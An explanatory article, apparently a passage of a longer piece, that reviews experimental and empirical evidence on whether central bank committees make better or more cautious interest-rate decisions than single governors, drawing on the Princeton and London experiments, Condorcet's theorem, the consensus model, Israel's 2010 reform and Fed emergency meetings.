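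The other half of the gap looks like an effect of individual practice, but it may partly reflect what the students learned from their group. Individual scores in the interest-rate game improved between the first ten games and games 21–30, while the students were playing together, but not within either block.

The relevant figure depends on the governor's experience. A governor who has always worked alone is more like a student in the first block, where the gap with a group is more than four points. One who has spent years discussing interest rates with colleagues is more like a student in the second block, where the gap is less than two points.

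### Have the results held up?

The working paper appeared in 2000, and the journal version, *Are two heads better than one?* (2005), kept its main conclusions. The figures Blinder and Morgan later quoted from the journal version, 88.3 for groups and 85.3 for individuals, match those in the working paper.

Blinder and Morgan repeated the interest-rate game at Berkeley and again found that groups did better and were no slower. A separate team, Lombardelli and colleagues, confirmed in London that groups score higher but did not report on speed, so the evidence on speed in these studies comes from one team.

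*Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of the Fed's deliberations, cites the Princeton result as evidence that groups make better policy decisions than individuals.

Some newer work replaces the students with AI. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play the members of the Fed's committee, debate the options and vote. The system predicted the Fed's decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75% accuracy. That accuracy doesn't show that the decisions were right, because a model that perfectly imitated the Fed would repeat its mistakes. The study compared its simulated committee with other forecasting methods and did not test whether a group sets rates better than one person.

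### Students, small stakes and a shared goal

The results may not apply to central bankers, because the subjects were students with no staff, no forecasts and little experience. The model economy was also much simpler than a real one, but Blinder and Morgan argue that it puzzled the students about as much as a real economy puzzles professionals, because the students did not know how it worked.

The students in Blinder and Morgan's experiment may differ from central bankers in temperament. Blinder and Morgan thought the students usually decided too quickly, even though the urn game rewarded accuracy far more than speed. Central bankers are more often accused of waiting too long. The experiment found that impatient people do not slow down when they join a group, but this is only weak evidence about cautious people, who might reinforce one another's wish to wait.

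The stakes were small as well. The interest-rate game paid 25 cents for each point of a student's average score, and most students earned $21 or $22 out of a possible $25. An advantage of three points over a whole session was worth 75 cents. It is hard to say whether higher stakes, such as the risk of losing a career or causing a recession, would favor groups or individuals. They might make a lone governor prepare more carefully, and they might make committee members more afraid of blame.

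The students also had a shared goal. They knew from the scoring formula exactly how much missing the inflation target mattered relative to missing the unemployment target, and all five earned the same score. This removed the disputes between hawks and doves that can divide a real committee. The result therefore applies best to central banks with a clear target that members accept, and is less informative about committees that disagree over their goals.

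The students also all saw the same numbers, but this limitation matters less for monetary policy. Blinder points out that virtually all the data relevant to an interest-rate decision are common knowledge, and members of the Fed's committee receive the same staff briefing. In many other organisations, each member knows something the others do not. A group might then gain more from talking, but it would also have to get its members to reveal what they know.

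Another problem is that Blinder and Morgan compared their groups with students who played alone and could not communicate with anyone, whereas a real single governor has economists to consult and usually a committee of advisers. The experiment shows that five people who talk and decide together do better than one person working alone. To test whether voting matters as well as discussion, an experimenter would have to let all five people talk in every session but, in some sessions, let only one of them decide.

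## Why did groups outperform their own members?

A group can beat its average member in two ways. Voting cancels mistakes that only a minority makes, even if members don't know what the others think. Members can also learn from one another, which requires them to see or hear the others' views.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how majority voting affects a group's accuracy. His theorem applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is right. It assumes that each member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with every two members added to an odd-sized group, and approaches certainty as the group becomes very large.

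A majority of five is wrong when three, four or all five members are wrong. If q is each member's chance of error, then:

P(majority wrong) = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The 10 and the 5 are the number of ways to pick three or four members out of five.

In the Princeton interest-rate game, students playing alone first moved the rate in the wrong direction 15.7% of the time. If five members each erred independently at that rate, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them were wrong would be 2.75%, 0.26% and 0.01%, so the majority would be wrong about 3.0% of the time. The majority would be wrong 6.6% of the time in a group of three and 0.7% in a group of nine.

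The real groups of five were wrong 9.5% of the time, three times as often as the theorem predicts. They achieved about half of the predicted improvement.

### Shared data and shared mistakes

The theorem does not apply here because the students' mistakes were not independent. A student playing alone managed a separate economy with its own random noise, but the five members of a group all saw the same economy. If noise pushed unemployment down for two quarters in a row, all five saw what looked like a lasting shock, so most of them could make the same mistake, and a majority vote would not correct it.

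People can make the same mistakes without speaking to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that have this effect, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and a noisy or overheated room. The Princeton students had the same data on the screen and had all taken a course in macroeconomics. They also talked before deciding, which linked their judgments more directly.

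*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) adapts Condorcet's result to this case. The jurors differ only in how they interpret the evidence, which is sometimes so misleading that even an ideal interpreter would reach the wrong verdict, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to agree with the ideal interpreter, but the majority's chance of being right can never exceed the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

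An invented example shows how this could produce results like Princeton's. Suppose the data are misleading in 9% of games, and each student independently misreads the data 8% of the time. A student alone is wrong in 15.6% of games, either by misreading good data (0.91 × 0.08 = 7.3%) or by correctly reading misleading data (0.09 × 0.92 = 8.3%). A majority of five misreads the data less than 0.5% of the time, but it is still wrong in 9.4% of games because correctly reading misleading data gives the wrong answer. A majority of a thousand students would be wrong in 9%. Other assumptions could also fit the Princeton figures, but some limit of this kind must apply to any group that works from one set of noisy statistics.

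### The London experiment

The Princeton experiment showed that groups did better but not why. Lombardelli and colleagues at the Bank of England designed another experiment to find out. They ran it over ten evenings in late 2001 with 170 students at the London School of Economics, in 34 committees of five.

The students steered a two-equation economy that suffered random noise and one lasting shock per game. They had to keep output at 5 and inflation at 2.5%, and their score in each period was:

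score = 100 − 40 × |output − 5| − 40 × |inflation − 2.5|

These students lost four times as many points as the Princeton students for the same miss, so their scores were lower and some were negative. They knew that a structural change would come in every game but, unlike the Princeton students, did not know the odds of its coming at any particular time.

Each session had 16 rounds of ten periods. The students played alone in rounds 1–4, as a committee in rounds 5–12, and alone again in rounds 13–16. In the committee rounds, each member voted on a separate computer, and the program set the interest rate at the median, the middle of the five votes when put in order. Using the median limits the effect of a single extreme vote. If the votes were 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 12%, the median would be 5%, while the average would be 6.4%.

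After each vote, members saw all five votes, without names. They could talk during four of the committee rounds and had to keep silent during the other four, in an order that varied at random between committees. Members used separate computers because, in trials where a committee shared one, whoever typed in the votes tended to become its chair.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Individuals, all eight solo rounds | 41 |
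| Individuals, rounds 13–16 | 51 |
| Third-best member of each committee, rounds 13–16 | about 55 |
| Best member of each committee, all eight solo rounds | 65 |
| Committees with discussion | 67 |
| Committees without discussion | 69 |
| All committee rounds | 68 |
| Near-optimal rule | 85 |

The last row comes from a computer that knew the equations and the shock and followed a nearly optimal formula. Individuals averaged 41 and committees 68, so committees closed about three-fifths of the gap between individuals and the computer.

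The figure of 41 understates how well practised individuals can do, because it includes a first round in which students averaged only 23. In their last four rounds, individuals averaged 51. Committees scored 17 points higher than that, closing half of the gap. This comparison slightly favours individuals, who had more practice by then than in earlier rounds.

### Cancelled mistakes or pooled judgment?

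Lombardelli and colleagues split the committees' advantage into two parts. The first arises because a few very bad players lower the average individual score but need not affect a median vote. The researchers measured this benefit by comparing the five members' average score with that of the median player, the third best of the five. They attributed any committee gain beyond the median player's score to pooling.

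Their first calculation starts from round 4, the last round before the committees formed. Individuals averaged about 35 in that round, so committees did about 33 points better. Both parts of this gain were statistically significant, but the part beyond the median player also includes whatever the students learned from eight more rounds of practice.

The stricter calculation uses the last four rounds, when the students went back to playing alone. Their scores fell, although they had just as much experience as before, and the median player scored 12.9 points less than the committees had. The full gap between committees and individuals at that stage was about 17 points, so roughly 4 points came from cancelling bad play and 13 from pooling.

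The 13 points probably overstate how much members learned from one another. Suppose five equally skilled players vote with independent errors. The median player is no better than the average one, so the calculation would attribute none of the group's advantage to voting. Yet the middle vote would typically miss the right rate by only a little over half as much as a single vote does. Because a different member can cast the middle vote each time, the committee can beat all five members without anyone learning anything. Claussen and colleagues would call this pooling by voting. The London students saw the same data, so their errors were not fully independent and the effect would have been smaller, but the method still counts all of it as pooling. Hiding members' votes from one another in some rounds would have helped to separate the effect of learning from that of voting.

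Some evidence also suggests that players learned. The standard deviation of individual scores fell from 76 in the first round to 35 in the last, and the very low scores of the early solo rounds had disappeared by the final ones. The worst players improved most. Some of the improvement came from ordinary practice, since scores also rose within each block of solo rounds. Lombardelli and colleagues had designed a version with no committee rounds, which would have shown how much people improve alone, but the students who came did not want to play it.

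### Did committees beat their best members?

The committees averaged 68, slightly above the 65 their best members averaged alone. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, so chance could quite easily explain it.

The result also depends on how one picks the best member. The 65 belongs to the player with the highest average over all eight solo rounds, four of which came before the players had much practice. When Lombardelli and colleagues judged players by the last four rounds only, committees no longer beat their best member, though they still clearly beat the second best. But the top scorer of five over just four rounds was probably lucky as well as skilful, so this is a hard test for the committee.

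A central bank that wanted to rely on its best member would have to identify that person beforehand. In half of their sessions at Berkeley, Blinder and Morgan compared students' solo scores before and after group play and found a correlation of 0.45. Early scores therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in later ones, even though the game had not changed. Lombardelli and colleagues argue similarly that a committee is the safer choice if nobody can tell in advance who the best decision-maker is.

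### Why did discussion add nothing?

Committees that could talk scored 67 and silent ones scored 69, a difference that was not significant. Lombardelli and colleagues had strongly expected discussion to help, and it had seemed to do so in trials with Bank of England staff.

The London students may have learned enough by watching how their colleagues voted and what happened next, as people can pick up snooker or chess by observing good players. Talking could not reveal any new data, because all five members already had the same figures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion is most useful when members begin with different information or ways of thinking, and people who already know and think the same things gain little from it.

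Some committees discussed how the economy worked, while others talked only about which rate to set. A questionnaire that the students completed before and after the session shows that their beliefs differed and that experience did not always correct them. They learned a good deal about how quickly interest rates affect inflation, but their estimates of how strongly rates affect output got worse. The average estimate rose from 0.50, the true value, before the game to 0.65 after it. Voting does not correct an error like this when most members have drawn it from the same experience.

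Discussion can also do harm. Lombardelli and colleagues cite psychological research in which talking pushed groups further in the direction they already favoured. *How Central Banks Take Decisions* lists this polarisation among the pitfalls of sharing information in a monetary committee, along with groupthink and information cascades, in which people follow earlier speakers instead of their own judgment. Some committees in London could therefore have gained from talking while others lost, even though the averages were similar.

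The economist Thomas Sargent suggested a version of the game in which members would have information to share. Each member received a private signal that the structural change had happened, with a delay of up to two periods that varied randomly between members. Anyone who got the signal early could immediately alert the others. Committees averaged 73.4 with discussion and 65.2 without it. Only 15 students in three committees played this version, too few for a statistical test, so the eight-point difference is only weak evidence that discussion helps when members have different information.

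Monetary policymakers mostly share the same data, and in that respect the main London game is the closer match. But the London students had far more chances to learn by watching. They saw 80 sets of votes and their results in eight committee rounds, within a couple of hours. A central bank that sets rates eight times a year would take ten years to produce as many, and its economy would have changed in the meantime. Members of a real committee may therefore need to explain their reasoning to each other to learn what the students learned from votes alone. Lombardelli and colleagues expect discussion to be valuable in real policymaking, which is much more complex than their game.

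### Committees that moved rates less

Lombardelli and colleagues measured how much individuals and committees in London moved interest rates, using the standard deviation of the rates set within a round. They found that 92% of individuals moved rates more than the near-optimal rule did, compared with 9% of committees.

The committees that moved rates least also gained most from pooling. On average, a committee whose standard deviation was 0.1 percentage points lower gained about 8 points more. It would be easy to conclude that committees did well because they were cautious, but at least three other explanations fit the same pattern:

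- **Bad results force large moves.** A committee that has let inflation run away has to change the rate sharply to bring it back. Its low score and its large moves then have the same cause, the earlier mistake.
- **Understanding produces both.** Members who have worked out how the economy responds will score well and will also have less reason to keep adjusting the rate.
- **The voting method smooths the rate.** The median ignores the jumpiest member, so a committee can move the rate less than its members would alone, even if none of them has become more cautious.

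Luck also affects scores, because an early shock gives the economy more time to drift and leaves the committee more to correct. Each period's delay in the shock added about 2.4 points to a committee's score. Lombardelli and colleagues controlled for the timing of the shock and for lasting differences between committees, and still found lower scores in rounds with more movement. That makes differences in members' ability a less likely explanation, but committees may still have made large moves in response to bad results within a round.

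The near-optimal rule is also evidence against the simple view that more caution is better. It moved rates more than most committees did, and its response just after the shock was much larger than theirs. Yet the committees that responded least in that period gained most from pooling. Lombardelli and colleagues suggest that small moves may help people learn, because the data are easier to read when the policymaker adds less noise. Testing whether caution itself raises scores would require an experiment that limits how far some committees, chosen at random, can move the rate.

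### Can members' scores predict the group's score?

If a group followed one kind of member, that member's solo results should predict how well the group does. Blinder and Morgan tested this with the 20 groups in each Princeton experiment. They used the average result of the five members, the median member's result and the best member's result to predict the group's score, lag and accuracy.

Neither the members' average, the median member nor the best member predicted group results well. The members' average lag explained about a third of the differences in lag between groups, but in the interest-rate game their average score explained almost none of the differences in group scores. The median member's lag explained more of the differences in lag, 54% in the urn game and 42% in the interest-rate game, but groups with a higher-scoring median member tended to score slightly lower in the interest-rate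 game. The best member's results explained at most 28% of the differences on any measure. Blinder and Morgan concluded that the whole was "something different from—and generally better than—the sum of its parts".

A more mundane explanation for the failure is that solo scores may have been too noisy to show who was good at the game. When Blinder and Morgan tested whether individual players differed reliably from one another, only 4 of 100 stood out in the urn game and 15 of 100 in the interest-rate game, compared with about five expected by chance in each. With so little measurable difference in skill and only 20 groups to compare, group scores might have been hard to predict even if every group had copied its median member exactly.

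Evidence from more groups supports this reading. The Berkeley experiment added 42 groups, of four or eight students. When Blinder and Morgan used the Princeton and Berkeley results together, the members' average score before group play explained 32% of the differences in group scores. They estimated the relationship as:

group score = 56.77 + 0.386 × members' average solo score

In the Berkeley games, adding the best member's score only slightly improved predictions of how well a group did, and the spread of skill within a group made no difference. This agrees with the London finding that committees do more than copy one member, but neither result shows whether groups do better because of learning or because errors cancel out.

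The formula implies that weaker players gain more from a group. Members who average 70 alone can expect a group score of about 84, a gain of 14 points, while members who average 80 can expect about 88, a gain of 8. Part of the difference may be practice or luck, because people who start badly have more room to improve and some were merely unlucky at first. But Lombardelli and colleagues also found the largest improvements among the weakest players. If the same holds in central banks, a committee adds more the weaker the governor who would otherwise decide alone.

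## Are real committees more cautious than single governors?

After Israel replaced its single governor with a committee, its central bank left the interest rate unchanged much more often and made smaller changes. The committee probably caused some of this difference, but the economy was also calmer. A committee that changes rates less often can still respond quickly. In 2008 and 2020, the Fed's committee agreed on emergency cuts the same day it met.

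### How disagreement can keep a rate unchanged

Francisco Ruge-Murcia and Alessandro Riboni, the two economists who studied the Israeli reform, explain this caution with what they call the consensus model. Its members all want the same inflation rate, but some worry more than others about exceeding it and so prefer a higher interest rate. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni write each member's preferred rate as:

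preferred rate = a + b × inflation + c × output + shock

Here b and c measure how strongly each member's preferred rate responds to inflation and output. Only a differs between members, so economic news moves everyone's preferred rate by the same amount, and the same member is always the most hawkish.

A simple majority first decides whether to consider raising or lowering the rate. Members then vote on a series of tiny steps in that direction, and each step needs more than a simple majority to pass. The meeting ends when a step fails.

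Suppose five members prefer 3.00%, 3.25%, 3.50%, 3.75% and 4.00%, and four must agree to each quarter-point change. If the rate is 2.75%, all five vote to raise it to 3.00%. The first member then objects to going higher, but the other four raise it to 3.25%. The second member then objects too, leaving only three votes for another rise, so the rate stays at 3.25%. A single governor with the median member's view would set it at 3.50%.

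The rate stays where it is if it is already between 3.25% and 3.75%, which is the committee's inaction range. At 3.40%, for example, three members want a rise and two want a cut, so neither side has four votes. Requiring unanimity would widen the range to 3.00–4.00%, while a bare majority would shrink it to a single point, the median member's preferred rate of 3.50%. The range also narrows as members' views converge, and it would disappear under any of these voting rules if all five preferred 3.50%.

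The inaction range can keep a committee from making changes it would soon reverse. Suppose the rate is 3.50% and news raises everyone's preferred rate by 0.25 points at each of the next two meetings, then lowers it by 0.25 points at the third. A single governor with the median view goes to 3.75%, then 4.00%, then back to 3.75%. The committee stays at 3.50% at the first meeting, moves to 3.75% at the second and stays there at the third. Both end at 3.75%, after three changes by the governor and one by the committee.

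However, the committee's rate also depends on the rate it started from. With the original preferences, a committee that starts at 2.75% stops at 3.25%, and one that starts at 4.25% stops at 3.75%. Two committees with identical members and economies could therefore keep their rates half a point apart until something changed.

### Does the model describe real committees?

Few committees have a written rule that requires more than a majority. In Israel, three votes out of six are enough if the governor's is one of them, according to the Bank of Israel's translation of the law. The model therefore assumes an unwritten custom. *The Role of the Chairman* gives one reason for such a custom, which is that chairs protect their own credibility and the committee's by proposing only what a clear majority will accept.

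In *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020) acknowledge that their earlier assumption of a supermajority was "ad-hoc" and show that bargaining can produce a similar result. If both the chair and the median member must consent to a change, a rate that lies between their preferred rates will not change, because any move would make one of them worse off.

The consensus model fits the data fairly well. In *Monetary Policy by Committee: Consensus, Chairman Dominance, or Simple Majority?*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010) compared it with three other models: one in which the chair dictates the decision, one in which the chair controls the agenda, and one in which the median member prevails. The consensus model came closest to the decisions of all five central banks they examined. The table gives the share of decisions that left the rate unchanged, from Ruge-Murcia (2010),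 *Making Monetary Policy by Committee*.

| Central bank | Actual decisions | Consensus model |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada | 42.0% | 54.4% |
| Bank of England | 73.1% | 75.2% |
| European Central Bank | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 68.4% | 69.7% |
| US Federal Reserve | 50.6% | 60.5% |

Ruge-Murcia also tested a model of a single governor. It predicted that none of these banks would ever leave the rate unchanged, because the governor in the model always sets exactly the preferred rate, which always moves at least slightly. Another model could easily predict better than that. A real governor who moves in quarter-point steps would leave the rate unchanged if the preferred rate rose from 3.50% to 3.55%. Some of the inaction explained by disagreement in the consensus model may therefore be due only to rounding.

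Riboni and Ruge-Murcia later answered this objection for the Fed. They considered a model in which the chair has full control but the rate changes only when it is more than 25 basis points from the chair's preferred rate. Their bargaining model still explained the Fed's decisions between 1974 and 2008 better.

The five banks also differ a great deal. Canada's council decides by consensus, yet it left the rate unchanged about as rarely as Israel's single governors did, so a committee does not by itself make a central bank inactive.

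### Israel before and after the reform

Israel allows a comparison of the two systems within one country. Its central bank announced decisions on a regular monthly schedule under both, so researchers can count the governor's decisions to leave the rate unchanged. At a bank without fixed dates, outsiders see rate changes but usually cannot tell when the bank considered a change and decided against it. Israel also targeted inflation throughout the period.

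Ruge-Murcia and Riboni collected 257 decisions from January 1995 to December 2015, 190 from before the new law took effect in June 2010 and 67 from after. The standard deviation in the table measures how widely the changes varied in size, counting each decision to make no change as zero.

| Who was governor | Decisions | Left the rate unchanged | Standard deviation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Frenkel, old law | 62 | 40% | 62 basis points |
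| David Klein, old law | 65 | 35% | 47 basis points |
| Stanley Fischer, old law | 63 | 44% | 27 basis points |
| **All decisions, old law** | **190** | **40%** | **47 basis points** |
| Stanley Fischer, new law | 37 | 62% | 17 basis points |
| Karnit Flug, new law | 30 | 83% | 9 basis points |
| **All decisions, new law** | **67** | **72%** | **14 basis points** |

Klein's figures include four decisions by an acting governor, Meir Sokoler.

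The single governors sometimes made very large changes, with Frenkel and Klein moving the rate by as much as 200 basis points at once. Twice in 1996, the bank changed the rate and then reversed direction the following month. After the new law, the size of changes and the share of decisions that left the rate unchanged both differed from the earlier period, and the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was below 0.1% in each case.

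Fischer's decisions are the most informative because he led the bank under both systems. As a single governor, he left the rate unchanged 44% of the time. Under the new law, the committee he led did so 62% of the time, and the standard deviation of rate changes fell from 27 to 17 basis points. The published version, *Collective versus Individual Decision-Making* (Ruge-Murcia and Riboni, 2017), also concludes that the status quo bias is larger under a committee.

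### Could the economy explain the difference?

Inflation was extremely volatile in the earlier period, so any decision-maker would have had more reason to change the rate. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni tried to allow for this with two simulations. In the first, they estimated how the single governors had responded to inflation and unemployment, and applied that response to the conditions the committee later faced. In the second, they simulated how a committee following the consensus model would have set the rate before June 2010.

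In the earlier period, the simulated committee left the rate unchanged 57% of the time, compared with 40% for the real governors. The standard deviation of its changes was 34 basis points, compared with 47 for the governors. It still moved the rate substantially when inflation jumped, but it never made a 200-basis-point change.

The share of unchanged decisions rose by 32 percentage points after the reform. As a rough division, putting a committee in charge of the old economy accounts for 17 of those points, and the change in the economy for the other 15. By the same reasoning, the committee explains about two-fifths of the fall in the size of changes.

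Even this estimate may overstate the committee's role. For all five central banks in the earlier table, the consensus model predicted more inaction than actually occurred, by one to 12 percentage points. If it did the same for Israel before 2010, the 17 points attributed to the committee would shrink.

The other simulation is much weaker evidence about inaction. Its governor left the rate unchanged only 1.8% of the time, although Israel's real governors had done so in 40% of their decisions. Most of the gap between the simulated governor's 1.8% and the committee's 72% therefore comes from a model in which a governor never hesitates to change the rate. The standard deviation of rate changes was 22 basis points for the simulated governor and 14 for the committee. This comparison is more useful, but it depends on the same model.

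The model's estimates for Israel imply an inaction range about 1.8 percentage points wide, which would mean that two members near the middle of the committee disagreed by almost two points about the right interest rate. That is a huge disagreement by central bank standards, so the model may be counting other reasons for leaving the rate alone as disagreement.

### How strong is the Israeli evidence?

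Rate changes began shrinking long before the committee existed. Their standard deviation had already dropped from 62 basis points under Frenkel to 27 under Fischer as single governor, so the further fall to 17 and then 9 could be part of the same trend. The share of decisions that left the rate unchanged is better evidence, because it stayed between 35% and 44% under three very different governors and rose only after the law changed.

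The financial crisis complicates the comparison of Fischer's two periods. It struck while Fischer was still deciding alone and called for a series of rate changes that a committee would probably have made too. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni advise caution about the result for this reason and because the samples are small.

The samples are so small that one decision could change whether the result is statistically significant. Under the new law, Fischer's bank left the rate unchanged in 23 of 37 decisions, and the probability of such a large increase in the share of unchanged decisions arising by chance was 4.4%. If the bank had changed the rate once more, the probability would have been about 7%, above the usual 5% limit. The test also treats each month's decision as independent, but a central bank that has just begun cutting rates is likely to cut again.

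Another problem is that a rate close to zero has little room to fall. Israel's rate reached 0.1% in early 2015 and stayed there for the rest of the year. Leaving out the nine decisions from April to December lowers the share of unchanged decisions under the new law from 72% to about 67%, so the zero bound explains only a little of the rise. A rate that is low but above zero may also discourage cuts, and leaving out those nine decisions would not remove that effect.

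The most awkward problem is how to classify the 16 decisions made between June 2010, when the law took effect, and the committee's first decision in October 2011. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni count them as collective because the minutes had begun to report what each of the bank's senior managers recommended, including recommendations that Fischer rejected. But Fischer still made those decisions alone, with advice, and they account for 16 of the 37 decisions in his second period, which is central to the comparison. Without separate figures for those months, it is impossible to tell whether the bank became more cautious when the minutes began to report the advisers' recommendations, when members began to vote, or when the economy settled down.

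The pattern of dissent does not fit the theory neatly either. At least one member dissented at 52% of meetings in the committee's first two years, and much less often afterwards. Yet a larger share of decisions left the interest rate unchanged under Flug, when dissents were rarer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if open disagreement were the main cause of inaction. This does not refute the theory, because members who compromise do not need to dissent, but low interest rates and mild inflation may explain the later inaction at least as well.

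Israel's committee probably made the interest rate somewhat less likely to change, since the steady record of the three single governors is hard to explain otherwise. But the committee probably caused much less than the full 32-point rise in the share of decisions that left the rate unchanged. The evidence that it made rate changes smaller is even weaker.

### Is caution an advantage?

Ruge-Murcia and Riboni draw no conclusion about whether the extra caution made Israelis better off. Their data record what the central bank did, but can't show whether different decisions would have brought inflation and employment closer to their goals.

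The best-known argument for caution is William Brainard's. Suppose inflation is one percentage point too high, and a one-point rise in the policy rate lowers it by one point on average. The true effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the central bank raises the rate by r points, the expected squared miss is:

expected loss = (1 − r)² + 0.25r²

The first term is the part of the problem that the bank expects to leave unsolved. The second is the risk from the policy, which grows with the size of the move. A one-point rise gives an expected loss of 0.25, while the best choice, a rise of 0.8 points, lowers it to 0.20.

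This supports moving the rate less, but not leaving it alone. In the example, doing nothing gives a loss of 1.00, five times that of the best choice. Brainard's policymaker responds to every piece of news, though less than fully, while a committee inside its inaction range doesn't respond at all. A committee also does less because its members disagree, whether or not they are uncertain, so it could end up with about the right amount of caution only by luck.

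A stronger case for inaction is that much economic news is noise. A committee that ignores small changes will avoid some false alarms, as in the example where the governor moved three times and the committee once. It may also protect the country from a governor who needlessly moves rates by one or two percentage points.

The argument against caution is strongest when problems grow if left alone, as inflation did in the Princeton game. In the consensus model, the delay is limited. If news keeps pushing the members' preferred rates up, the five-member committee soon starts raising its rate in step with them, staying a quarter of a point below the median. This lag may do little harm if the members disagree only slightly, but a deeply divided committee would fall much further behind.

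Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2009), in *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee*, describe a further drawback of committees. In their model, members who disagree and care about future decisions produce a policy that is both inert and inefficient. Today's rate stays in place if members can't agree on a change at the next meeting, so a member may oppose a change that suits present conditions because they fear being unable to undo it later. Everyone could then be worse off than if they could have made a binding agreement.

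Whether waiting is safer also depends on which mistake would be easier to correct. Uncertainty can be a reason to act if policymakers think that waiting too long would do more harm than acting too soon. At an emergency Federal Reserve meeting as the coronavirus spread, Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed told colleagues that they could always reverse a rate cut, but would find it harder to catch up once the economy had deteriorated. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed thought that doing too much was a much smaller risk than doing too little. Both remarks are in the transcript, *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 2, 2020*.

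### What committees do in an emergency

The consensus model implies that a committee will respond quickly to a large shock. Suppose the five members start with a rate of 3.50% and a crisis lowers everyone's preferred rate by a full point. The inaction range drops to 2.25–2.75%, so the committee immediately cuts to 2.75%. A single governor with the median view would cut at the same meeting, but slightly further, to 2.50%.

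On October 7, 2008, about three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Fed chair Ben Bernanke held a conference call with the committee. Lanman (2008) reported that staff briefed the members on markets and the economy. Bernanke then skipped the usual discussion of regional economies and proposed a joint interest rate cut with other central banks. All ten voting members supported it, according to the statement the Federal Reserve (2008) issued the next morning.

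The Fed cut its rate from 2% to 1.5% on October 8, 2008, alongside the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the central banks of Canada, Sweden and Switzerland. China cut its rates by 27 basis points later that day, and the Bank of Japan expressed support (ThinkAdvisor, *Seven major central banks cut interest rates*, 2008).

Israel still had a single governor, Fischer, who cut the rate by 50 basis points on October 7, one day before the committees of six central banks acted jointly. The difference is tiny, and the six banks also had to agree on a common time for their announcement.

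A committee that votes quickly may still have recognised the problem late. The Fed had kept its rate at 2% from April until that October, according to Treasury & Risk's *How quantitative easing came to be* (2014). Nobody can say whether Bernanke alone would have cut sooner. Looking only at emergency votes also makes committees seem better than they are, because there is no vote to study when members should have called a meeting but didn't.

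On the evening of Monday, March 2, 2020, the Fed's committee met by videoconference, two weeks before its next scheduled meeting. Jerome Powell, then chair, proposed cutting interest rates by 50 basis points. He said that the outlook had begun to worsen only about ten days earlier, and that until then it had seemed possible to wait until at least April before considering a response.

The nine other voting members all said yes that evening. Powell held back his own vote until the morning so that the decision would become final just before its release, after a call between G7 finance ministers and central bank governors. The final vote was 10–0, and the Fed announced the cut, to a range of 1–1.25%, at 10 a.m. on March 3.

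Loretta Mester of the Cleveland Fed supported the move "somewhat reluctantly" because she had hoped to wait until it was clear whether the virus would reduce demand as well as supply. The Fed's staff had told the meeting that the virus had not yet affected hard US data. The committee's decision lag was close to zero by Blinder and Morgan's measure, which counts new data rather than hours. The committee acted on falling share prices, reports from businesses and news from abroad.

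This was the first of five emergency policy meetings that month, according to Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026).

On Sunday, March 15, 2020, the committee met again, two days before its scheduled meeting, and cut the rate by a full percentage point to 0–0.25%. It also agreed to buy at least $500 billion of government bonds and $200 billion of mortgage-backed securities. The vote was 9–1. The meeting ran from 10 a.m. to 2:40 p.m., according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020).

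Mester dissented in favour of a cut of 50 basis points, which would have left some room for later cuts, once markets were working well enough for lower rates to reach borrowers. Other participants who preferred the smaller cut also worried that a second large move in two weeks would send too gloomy a signal. Richard Clarida, a Fed governor, accepted that the full cut would leave less room for later ones, but thought holding back also had a drawback when the danger was already so clear.

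The transcripts show more doubt than the vote does. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Raphael Bostic, Robert Kaplan and Randal Quarles also had reservations. Kaplan and Quarles had votes, and both supported the full cut. If the Fed had needed eight votes out of ten, those two and Mester could have forced a smaller cut by holding out together. Members who could have bargained for a compromise gave way instead, which the consensus model does not predict.

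Discussion also made one part of the response stronger, which shows that a committee does not always water down what its chair proposes. The staff's draft promised bond purchases of $500 billion and $200 billion. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed, following up on comments by Kashkari, suggested adding "at least" before both figures. Clarida agreed, and the final statement included the change.

### Preparation and delegation

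The Fed's committee could act this quickly because much of the work was done before it met. By the time it met on March 2, Powell had spoken to every participant that day and the staff had distributed the documents for the vote. Before the meeting on Sunday, March 15, the staff sent memos on the policy options on Thursday and Saturday, along with a draft statement. Powell had again discussed the proposed cut with each member, according to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020*.

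A chair can use these private conversations to find out who objects and adjust the proposal before anyone has to vote. The formal meeting may then last only a few hours, but members have also spent time working towards agreement beforehand.

The chair could also take some actions without waiting for a vote. In the week before the March 15 meeting, trading in US government bonds began to break down. Powell, "in consultation with the FOMC", instructed the New York Fed's trading desk to buy bonds with a wider range of maturities. The desk bought $37 billion on Friday, March 13, about three times its previous daily record. The committee approved these transactions unanimously two days later.

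Powell also had standing authority to approve cheaper and longer loans through swap lines, through which the Fed supplies dollars to other central banks, although the committee discussed and supported the changes. When the committee voted for new bond purchases, it set minimum totals but let the trading desk choose the daily pace. The desk planned to buy $40 billion on the Monday alone.

In the first hours of a crisis, the Fed relied partly on one person acting within limits that the committee had set or could review soon afterwards. Changing the interest rate still required a vote. This arrangement weakens some of the protection a committee offers, since members may find it hard to reverse a purchase that has already calmed the market. But it allows a central bank to have a committee and still act quickly.

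Israel's reform also allowed for emergencies. The law lets the committee change the rate between scheduled decisions and, in special cases, meet by any means of communication that lets all participants hear one another. Any two members can require the governor to call a special meeting, up to 12 times a year. The law therefore still allows the bank to act in a crisis, even though its ordinary decisions have become more cautious.

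### Why were the students no slower?

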